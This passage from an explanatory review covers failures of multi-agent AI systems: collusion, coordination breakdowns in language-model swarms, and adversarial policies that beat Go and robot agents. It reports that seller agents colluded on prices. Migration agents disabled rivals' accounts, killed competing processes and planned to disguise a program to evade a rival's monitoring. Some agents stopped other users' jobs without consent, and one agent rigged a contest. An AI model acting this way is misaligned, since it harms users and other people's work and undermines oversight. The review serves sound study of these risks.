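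The shared system also has to enforce the limit. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated language-model agents competing over prices and scarce computing time. Instructions to behave fairly or avoid collusion were often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced them. A job queue, for example, could give every job a place in line so that agents gain nothing by asking again.

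Showing agents the total is less reliable. Suppose four agents each contribute 2 and can see that the total is 8 and the threshold is 10. If each adds the remaining 2, the total jumps to 16. The agents also need a rule for dividing what is left, because identical agents that see the same number are especially likely to each claim all of it at the same time. Agents also sometimes make the opposite error and use too little, as in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026).

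Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model collaborates. In a market, such a forum can do harm. When Anthropic gave three to eight competing sellers a private channel, the sellers explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

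Using varied agents reduces the correlation between their choices but may not change the average choice. Four different agents that each contribute 3 still contribute 12 in total. Variety can also make overload more frequent. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) tested agents that knew neither the capacity of a shared resource nor how many others were using it. Mixing models and letting the agents learn brought overload close to zero when the resource was abundant, but increased it when the resource was scarce.

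One possible reason, based on the variance formula, is that the combined demand of independent agents stays close to its average. If the combined demand of 100 agents averages 50 and capacity is 40, independent agents exceed capacity about 97 per cent of the time, while perfectly correlated agents exceed it half the time, though by much more. Variety therefore works best when average demand is already below capacity.

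One agent's caution usually does little for the group. Manheim considers satisficing, or settling for a good enough result instead of the best one, and quantilisers, which choose at random among the better options. Both can stop an agent from over-optimising by itself, but Manheim argues that they do not prevent systemic failures caused by interaction. If three agents contribute 3 each and a cautious one contributes 2, the total is 11, still over the threshold of 10, and the goal collapses. The cautious agent would have to contribute only 1 to prevent this, and it cannot know that without seeing the total. Even if all four draw evenly from between 2 and 3, the total averages 10, so it crosses the threshold half the time. One agent matters even less in a larger group. If 100 agents contribute 3 each and the threshold is 250, one that withdraws entirely lowers the total only from 300 to 297.

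One agent can limit an escalation that depends on its response. If bordeebook had refused to charge more than $200, profnath's price would have stopped at $199.66. In Wu and Zeevi's model, one seller that takes its rival's price into account is enough to bring a two-seller market to the competitive price, and that seller earns more than a rival that ignores the other's price.

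## Coordination breakdown between agents with compatible goals

Agents that take one another into account can still fail, because many tasks succeed only if the agents' actions fit together. Manheim notes that coordinating is especially hard when agents know little about one another's goals. Even agents with compatible goals may learn incompatible conventions, waste effort competing for a resource, or misjudge what a partner is planning or why.

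### Conventions learned in self-play

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and nothing if they differ. In self-play, one learner controls both players. If it chooses A with probability p, the choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p is one half. If chance pushes p above one half early in training, A becomes the better choice, and the learner drifts towards always choosing it. If p falls below one half instead, the learner drifts towards B.

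Each trained agent earns 1 in every round with a copy of itself. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, and two agents earn 1 if both runs ended at the same action and 0 otherwise. The average is one half, the same as for two players who choose by coin toss. An agent's training record doesn't show the problem, because its only partner learned the same action.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) studies agents that must cooperate with a stranger without time to adapt. In its lever game, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settled on one of the nine and received 1 in training, but failed with separately trained partners. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of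 0.11.

Their remedy, other-play, changes the training partner. In every training game it shuffles the labels of whatever is interchangeable, here the nine equal levers, separately for each player. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

J(π, φ(π))

over all such shufflings φ, where J is the team's expected payoff and φ(π) is the same policy with shuffled labels. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now meets a partner that may pull any of the nine. The 0.9 lever has a payoff of its own, so shuffling never moves it. Other-play agents chose it both in training and with strangers.

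Hu and colleagues proved that when actions carry no meaningful labels, an agent whose partner uses other-play can do no better than to use it too. Other-play cannot help in the game with A and B, where every policy averages one half after shuffling. If the game had a third option worth 0.6, other-play would choose it. People often solve such games through labels that mean something to both of them, as when two friends separated in New York go to the same famous landmark. Other-play ignores these labels, and it needs a designer who knows which features of the game are interchangeable.

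### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi became a common test of these methods. The players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in the right order, for at most 25 points. Each player sees everybody's cards except its own, so it depends on hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example that, among self-play agents, the hint "blue" can come to mean that the partner should play its leftmost card. This code works well between agents that learned it together but misleads any other partner.

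Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when each was paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. Three-player scores in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) show that some of the coordination problem remained.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

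Other-play agents lost more than a quarter of their points when paired with agents trained separately by the same method. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if a partner with a fixed, simple policy had made them. At the first level of this training, a hint conveys only its literal content, so agents cannot develop a private code. These agents score about 3.5 points less than other-play agents when playing with copies of themselves, but 3 points more with separately trained partners. Both methods did much worse with Clone Bot, which imitates human players, so success with partners trained by the same method does not carry over to unfamiliar partners in general.

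Even cross-play can be too easy a test, because it usually pairs agents trained with the same code that differ only in their random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) pairs other-play agents that differ in network design and other implementation details, using the cooperative game Yokai. It excludes several versions because they played poorly even with copies of themselves, and of three network designs, only the two with memory produced competent players. Two developers who both say they use other-play may therefore produce very different agents.

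### Overcooked with human partners

Self-play has produced programs that beat champions at Go, but it can fail in teamwork. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain the difference with two small examples. In a competitive game, the agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, so a mistake by the opponent only helps, raising the agent's payoff from the expected 3 to 7. In a cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner's best move, and a mistake by the partner lowers its payoff from the expected 8 to 1.

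Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks have 400 time steps to deliver as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, and then plate and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchen layouts and trained two models to imitate human play, using separate parts of the data. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar human in the tests.

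Agents trained through self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with a simulated human partner they struggled to match a program that copied human moves. Training within a population of AI agents did not solve this. An agent trained alongside the imitation program did much better. In one typical failure, a pot still needs an onion, and the human is better placed to add it but fetches a plate instead. The agent expects an optimal partner to turn back for the onion, so it fetches a plate as well.

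Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though more weakly. Training with the imitator still helped, even though it predicted real players much less accurately than it predicted the stand-in. But a poor model can also do harm. One planning agent that used the imitator's predictions got stuck and scored far below one with the correct model.

### Partners that adapt

Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains with human partners to agents adapting to the person's play. Adapting is harder when the partner is also adapting. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) begins with a game in which Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and the table shows Alice's payoff.

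| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob is one of two grim-trigger players. One plays b1 until Alice first plays a2, and then b3 forever. The other plays b2 until Alice first plays a1, and then b3 forever. Alice would earn 2 per round if she knew which Bob she faced. Since her first move may permanently end cooperation, her best strategy is to choose a1 or a2 by coin toss and keep playing it, which earns her an average of 1.5 per round.

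One might blame this on Bob's refusal to forgive, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners who always do. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if, whenever Alice commits to one action for good, her average payoff eventually settles at the same value whatever happened before. Their main theorem concerns a game with N actions in which matching pays 1 and anything else pays 0. For every learning algorithm Alice might use, some open-ended Bob holds her average payoff below that of the best fixed action by at least

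½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. The bound is trivial for two actions. For ten it is about 0.32 per round, and it approaches one half as N grows.

The proof relies on the fact that testing an action fairly takes time. Bob keeps increasing the number of rounds Alice must stay with one action before his behaviour settles. If she keeps experimenting, no trial lasts long enough to reveal an action's long-run value, but if she commits to an action, it may be the wrong one. Some ordinary learners behave a little like this. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play and Alice has played a1 for 1,000 rounds. If she switches to a2, he will not follow until she has played it more than 1,000 times, and until then she gets nothing. After a 500-round trial, she would conclude that a2 is worthless, although it would eventually give her a payoff of 2 per round.

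The theorem concerns the worst case, in which a harmful Bob is tailored to Alice's algorithm. Real partners who want to cooperate have no reason to behave like him. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts rationally towards the shared goal, which is weaker than assuming that its strategy is fixed. The theorem still rules out a guarantee that holds for every adaptive partner, even when the partners are forgiving.

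### Outbidding an ally

Agents that have no convention to learn can still get in one another's way over money, time or computing power. In Manheim's model of unintended resource contention, each agent has limited funds and bids for part of a fixed resource. An agent that bids c₁ receives the share

R₁ = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

and has only its remaining funds to put that share to use. Every agent's goal is the combined result.

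Suppose two agents have 10 units each, and each must bid a whole number of units, at least 1. Each agent's output is its share multiplied by the funds it has left. Both want the combined output to be high, but each measures success by its own output.

| Bids of agents 1 and 2 | Output of agent 1 | Output of agent 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 5.3 | 3 | 8.3 |
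| 2 and 3 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 and 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

Each new bid is a best response to the other agent's last one, and when both bid 3, neither agent gains by changing its bid. Their shares are still equal, as they were at the start, but they produce 22 per cent less.

In a second version, which Manheim calls unnecessary contention, all agents have an identical reward function. If both agents in the example maximised the combined output, and each knew this of the other, neither would bid more than 1. The waste returns if they model each other wrongly. Suppose each agent believes that the other gets only half as much out of the resource as it really does. Raising its own bid from 1 to 2 then seems to increase the combined output from 6.75 to 6.83. Both agents therefore raise their bids, and the true total falls from 9 to 8.

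Manheim gives the example of research funding. Scientists whose projects would all do some good can spend so much effort competing for grants that the net effect is a loss. Citing the economist Elinor Ostrom, Manheim adds that people can limit such contests only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism, which agents can in turn exploit.

### Software teams that cannot merge their work

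Language-model agents can tell one another what they plan to do, which ought to prevent much of this coordination breakdown. Anthropic tested how much it helps by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each swarm worked for 12 hours with a shared forum and code repository, and each agent had its own virtual machine. Anthropic measured what fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) the swarm merged, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

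The fraction of pull requests merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply so for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Their agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. The merge rate measures how well the agents fitted their work together, but it is a poor measure of the work's quality, since none of the swarms produced a good game.

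Swarms of agents do better when no agent depends on another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, using 27 million tokens (units of text). Separate agents with assigned search areas found 21, using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those areas, and within them the two methods were about equally efficient. A missed flaw did not spoil another agent's search, whereas an incompatible change to shared code can make another agent's work useless.

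Smaller teams show similar losses. *CooperBench* (2026) found that two coding agents working together do much worse than one agent with the same total workload, a gap it calls the curse of coordination. It attributes part of this gap to agents' false expectations about what their teammates are doing. For instance, an agent that wrongly expects its partner to leave a function alone may write code that breaks when the partner changes that function.

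*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds the same kind of loss outside programming. In each task, two agents each see part of the information, and together they do worse than one agent that sees all of it. Either agent could solve the task alone with all the information, so a lack of problem-solving ability cannot explain the gap. The study divides the loss among four stages of the conversation: establishing common ground, asking questions, combining the answers and working out the solution afresh.

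### Conflicting instructions and assumed hostility

Anthropic also studied agents whose instructions really were incompatible, after seeing similar behaviour in a real deployment. Three copies of one model shared a server, and each had to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

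Anthropic sorted the endings into three kinds: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; and truce, where all agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable agents were not reliably less aggressive, since Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in text files or in notes on their code changes, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in.

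If every agent knew exactly what the others would do, the players of the A and B game would always match, but the three migration agents would still disagree, because the program could not end up in all three languages. Better predictions could have prevented the sabotage, which rested on a false belief about motives, but at least two of the three instructions would still have gone unfulfilled. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. Only the users could say whether they would have accepted the contest's result.

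### Separate agents for separate users

Most shared resources fall between these extremes. The users want different things and there is not enough for everybody, but a sensible compromise exists. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has their own agent. They tested up to five frontier models in 77 scenarios, by default 20 times each. The scenarios cover four settings: 4 to 16 researchers sharing an overnight computing budget, four programmers who need their fixes merged before a release, patients' agents seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arranging a group meal or trip.

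The table gives average scores as percentages, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. For the first two settings, 100 is the value of the best possible plan. For the clinic, the score is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 |
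| Release queue | 92, 93 | 81, 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3, 74.2 | 70.5, 65.3 |

The group meal and trip tasks tested whether the final order or booking honoured one user's explicit request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Scarcity cannot account for these gaps, because the coordinator faces the same shortage. In one budget scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million, so no plan could have met every user's needs. The coordinator does know more, because it reads every user's request, but how much this matters varies. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5's teams often had the facts but failed to act on them. For 80 per cent of the patients they missed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end.

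Agents in large teams also left the work to others. As budget teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent, and for GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for ranking the jobs. The release teams had a similar weakness, merging a more valuable fix before a less valuable one in only 19 to 49 per cent of pairs, while the coordinator did so in at least 97 per cent.

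Some of the behaviour is closer to real conflict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A takeover can therefore improve the group's total at the expense of the user whose job it ends, and the score does not settle whether that is fair. (A language model judged whether the owner had consented, and the study did not check its judgements against people's.)

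### Varied training partners

If an agent fails with unfamiliar partners because it has trained only with copies of itself, an obvious remedy is to train it with many different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents on a deliberately varied set of conventions and tested four kinds of agent with 25 people in an *Overcooked* kitchen. Its method, CoMeDi, was the only one to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner. The margin was barely statistically significant and came from one layout.

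An agent's training partners have to include the kind of partner it will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) examined an agent trained by fictitious co-play, a method that uses a diverse pool of partners. These partners played well in many different ways, but none had preferences of their own. When a human player collected only tomatoes, the agent still added onions, making worthless mixed soups. The study's remedy is to add partners with preferences that the game's scoring does not reward. This leaves the designer, rather than the agent, to anticipate what partners might prefer.

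### Communication

Messages helped greatly when agents had no other way to learn about one another. In the computing-budget setting, Opus 5 teams reached 30 per cent of the best plan with messages and 7 per cent without them, while Sonnet 5 teams reached 12 per cent with messages and 2 per cent without. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, direct messages often brought no benefit. In one set of runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time with messages and 81.0 per cent without them.

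Messages sometimes fail because they arrive too late. In the group meals and trips, Paliskara and colleagues found that in 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders, the user's special request had been sent to the agent that placed the final order. But the agent could see the message when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. Even then, it honoured the request only 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it could not see the message.

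Agents also withhold or discount information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they had in common favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. After discussion, Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Having agents trust one another more would be a poor fix, because it would also make them easier to deceive with false reports.

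Longer tasks make coordination harder still. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles had to complete tasks in an online fantasy world over 50 or more rounds. The best of four models succeeded in 52.0 per cent of tasks. Teams lost track of shared plans and confused their roles even though they could talk throughout. The models were small or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, so stronger models may well do better.

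### Leaders and stated priorities

A leader can rank jobs when no other agent does. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget. Every version improved on the leaderless team, including one that could only give advice. Leaders told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, though not in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, giving a leader sole control of the checkout made almost no difference. In a rerun of Opus 5's failed orders, 47.4 per cent met the request with a leader and 45.5 per cent without one. Like any other agent, the leader could place an order before reading its messages.

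Naming a leader does not guarantee that the other agents will follow it either. In Anthropic's game-building swarms, prompts that appointed a chief executive or assigned roles made little difference. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams of language models did up to 41.1 per cent worse than their best member on machine-learning tasks, even when they knew who the expert was. The teams tended to average expert and inexpert views, especially as they grew larger. This averaging also made them more robust against a hostile member, so a team that defers more readily to one agent may be easier to mislead.

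The value of central control also depends on the task. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that, in work by Google researchers, one multi-agent system did 80 per cent better than a single agent, while agents working in parallel without a coordinator did 57 per cent better. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Paliskara and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as finding that coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks, where each step builds on the one before.

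Clear priorities can replace a leader when the agents' main problem is deciding what comes first. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last fix. Teams with both a leader and these instructions reached 97 per cent of the best plan, above the coordinator's score, but with only five runs per scenario. In the clinic, agents received instructions to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, again above their coordinators. The coordinators did not have these instructions, so the comparison does not show that a team beats a single agent with the same instructions.

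Written rules against overriding other users and checking out early improved the Claude teams' group orders, but their results stayed well below the coordinator's, and agents went on overriding requests. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages worked better. It rescued 73.1 per cent of Opus 5's failed orders and 62.3 per cent of Sonnet 5's, compared with 45.5 and 30.3 per cent for a plain rerun. Only someone who controls the platform can add such a check, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents of different users will often meet in shared workspaces where nobody has appointed a leader or written any rules.

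## Adversarial exploitation of a fixed strategy

An opponent that profits from an agent's mistakes can search for them deliberately, whereas a partner with compatible goals has no reason to. The search is easiest when the agent's strategy stays fixed after deployment, because the opponent can keep trying different lines of play against the same strategy.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Every such game has a value v, the average payoff to player 1 when both players use equilibrium strategies. The exploitability of player 1's strategy s is how far its payoff can fall below that value:

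exploitability(s) = v − min u(s, t)

where u(s, t) is player 1's payoff and the minimum runs over every strategy t that the opponent could use. In matching pennies v is 0. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 earns (2p − 1)(2q − 1) on average, so its exploitability is |2p − 1|. This is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a player that always shows heads.

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. This guarantee requires no model of the opponent and holds even if the opponent knows the full strategy. However, the player may miss chances to exploit a weak opponent.

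The guarantee weakens when a strategy only approximates an equilibrium, as it must in any large game. If neither player could gain more than ε by switching, each strategy's exploitability is at most 2ε, so a close approximation is nearly safe. But knowing ε would require finding the best possible opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible states in Go at about 10^172, far too many to search. Researchers can only train opponents and measure how much they win, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. Self-play has the same limitation, since a program that cannot improve against itself may still lose to an opponent it has never played.

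With three players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose. Suppose three players each show a coin, and whoever differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and earn zero on average. If two of them always show heads while the third keeps tossing, the third differs half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. It could stop losing by always showing heads too. But if the other two both show the result of a single secret coin toss each round, the third loses an average of 1 a round whatever it does.

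Equilibrium also guarantees little when the players' goals are not opposed. In the heads-tails coordination game described earlier, player 1 can always show heads and expect player 2 to show tails, which gives each of them 2. If player 2 shows heads instead, both get nothing. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that in collaborative games such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable, so they studied only zero-sum games.

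An attacker in a cooperative game can minimize its victim's reward by sabotaging the game, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports tests in which an ordinary adversary reduced every victim's reward to zero by refusing to collect any coins. The paper proposes requiring the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. One adversary under this requirement exposed a victim whose strategy depended on agents passing each other clockwise, a weakness that a non-adversarial partner could also expose.

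### The risk of acting on a model

To earn more than the value of the game, an agent has to act on a model of its opponent, which leaves it open to exploitation. The table uses the earlier matching pennies example, in which player 1 believes that player 2 shows heads 60 per cent of the time.

| Player 1 shows heads | Payoff if the belief is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent of the time | 0 | 0 |
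| 60 per cent of the time | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| Always | 0.2 | −1 |

A small error in player 1's belief about player 2 has little effect: when player 1 always shows heads, each percentage point of error changes its payoff by 0.02. An opponent that reacts is a larger danger. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that an opponent may play one way at first and then exploit the response this provokes. In matching pennies, player 2 loses nothing by showing heads 60 per cent of the time while player 1 gathers data with a fair coin. Once player 1 always shows heads, player 2 can switch to tails.

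Restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced for poker in 2007, limits this exposure. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains it as the equilibrium of a modified game. In this game, a chance move forces the opponent to follow the model with probability w and otherwise lets it play freely. Only the opponent sees the outcome of this move, so the agent has to prepare for both cases. At w = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at w = 1 it is a best response to the model.

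In matching pennies, always showing heads earns 0.2w − (1 − w), or 1.2w − 1, in the modified game. This is positive only when w is above 5/6. Showing heads 60 per cent of the time earns a fifth as much at every w. The restricted Nash response is therefore to flip a fair coin when w is below 5/6 and to always show heads when it is above. A compromise has no advantage because it reduces the gain and the risk in the same proportion.

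Better compromises are possible in other games. One example is rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with an agent that believes its opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff if the belief is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
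| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The strategy in the second row mixes equilibrium play with always playing paper. The strategy in the third row, which is the restricted Nash response for any w between 2/3 and 8/9, gains twice as much for the same risk. It achieves two thirds of the full gain at one third of the full risk.

A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that a restricted Nash response is, for some ε, the best response to the opponent model among the ε-safe strategies. An agent can therefore decide how much it is willing to lose, then choose the strategy that does best against its model within that limit. *Safe Equilibrium* extends this approach to games with several players or partly shared interests by attaching a separate probability to each opponent's model.

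In poker, a restricted response with a carefully chosen w, typically 0.95 or 0.99, gains about as much as a full best response and is much less exploitable, according to *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) adapted the method to games too large to solve in full, and there too it did significantly better than a simple mixture of best response and equilibrium. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) ties the restriction to the agent's confidence in its model, which the agent updates after every hand. The agent still needs a limit on its losses, because more data only improves the model's description of past play and cannot rule out that the opponent played that way as bait.

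### Adversarial policies against simulated robots

These methods need a model of the opponent and a game small enough to analyse. An attacker that can play against its victim any number of times needs neither, because it can learn by trial and error. The result is an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular agent. Naive learners often fail because they assume that other agents are a fixed part of the environment, but for the attacker this assumption is correct if the victim's strategy never changes.

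Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play. They trained attackers for 20 million time steps against victims that had trained for at least 680 million. An attacker could see its victim's actions but not its internal workings. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of its games against the runner, while a blocker trained as an attacker won 86 per cent without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

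To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the adversarial blocker but lost 78 per cent against the ordinary one, far more than before. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing the runner through what it saw. Unfamiliarity alone could not explain this, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time.

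The attack's success varied by game and by victim. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses at once, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It won 88 per cent of games against one victim but only 62 and 45 per cent against two others, whom ordinary opponents beat more often. Four-legged robots, whose bodies give the attacker fewer joint positions to manipulate, were also harder to beat.

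Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the improved runner. The new attacker won at least as often as the first one had, but it did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner instead. This suggests that the extra training had removed the original weakness but left others.

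### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The robots were not very skilled, which might have explained their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

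KataGo normally predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, as if it were playing a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues built an attacker whose search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. This required gray-box access, meaning the attacker could run the network on any position but could not read its weights. The attacker's model of KataGo was also imperfect, because it left out KataGo's search, but the attacker still won even when KataGo searched heavily.

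The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computing budget. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer Go scoring rules that KataGo used. The flaw was narrow, and a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack in all 1,000 test games.

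Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker's success declined slowly as KataGo searched more.

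| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100 per cent |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7 per cent |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 per cent |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 per cent |

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games against the original program without the passing rule when that program used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

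Both attackers were poor Go players who lost to human amateurs, so their wins against KataGo did not come from general skill. The players cannot be ranked by who beats whom, because the attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the attackers.

The ring attack also worked against other superhuman programs. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned the method well enough to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time, without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anybody. An attacker can therefore develop a method on a program it can run freely and use it against one it has never had access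 to.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker was losing nearly every game, but after more training against the new networks it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two defences of their own.

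One defense was iterated training, in which an attacker and a defender improved against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues then trained or adapted attackers against the resulting systems.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Won by the attacker |
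|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 per cent |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| Iterated training | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| Iterated training | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81 per cent |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids this. Training the attacker took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

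The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker against the iterated program won only 4 per cent of games once the program searched 4,096 positions a move, and further training stopped helping. For the December 2023 network, the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But every defended program lost to some version of the ring attack, although the rings differed in ways people would find trivial. The programs had learned to handle the examples they saw but not the general idea, which people can easily explain to a novice.

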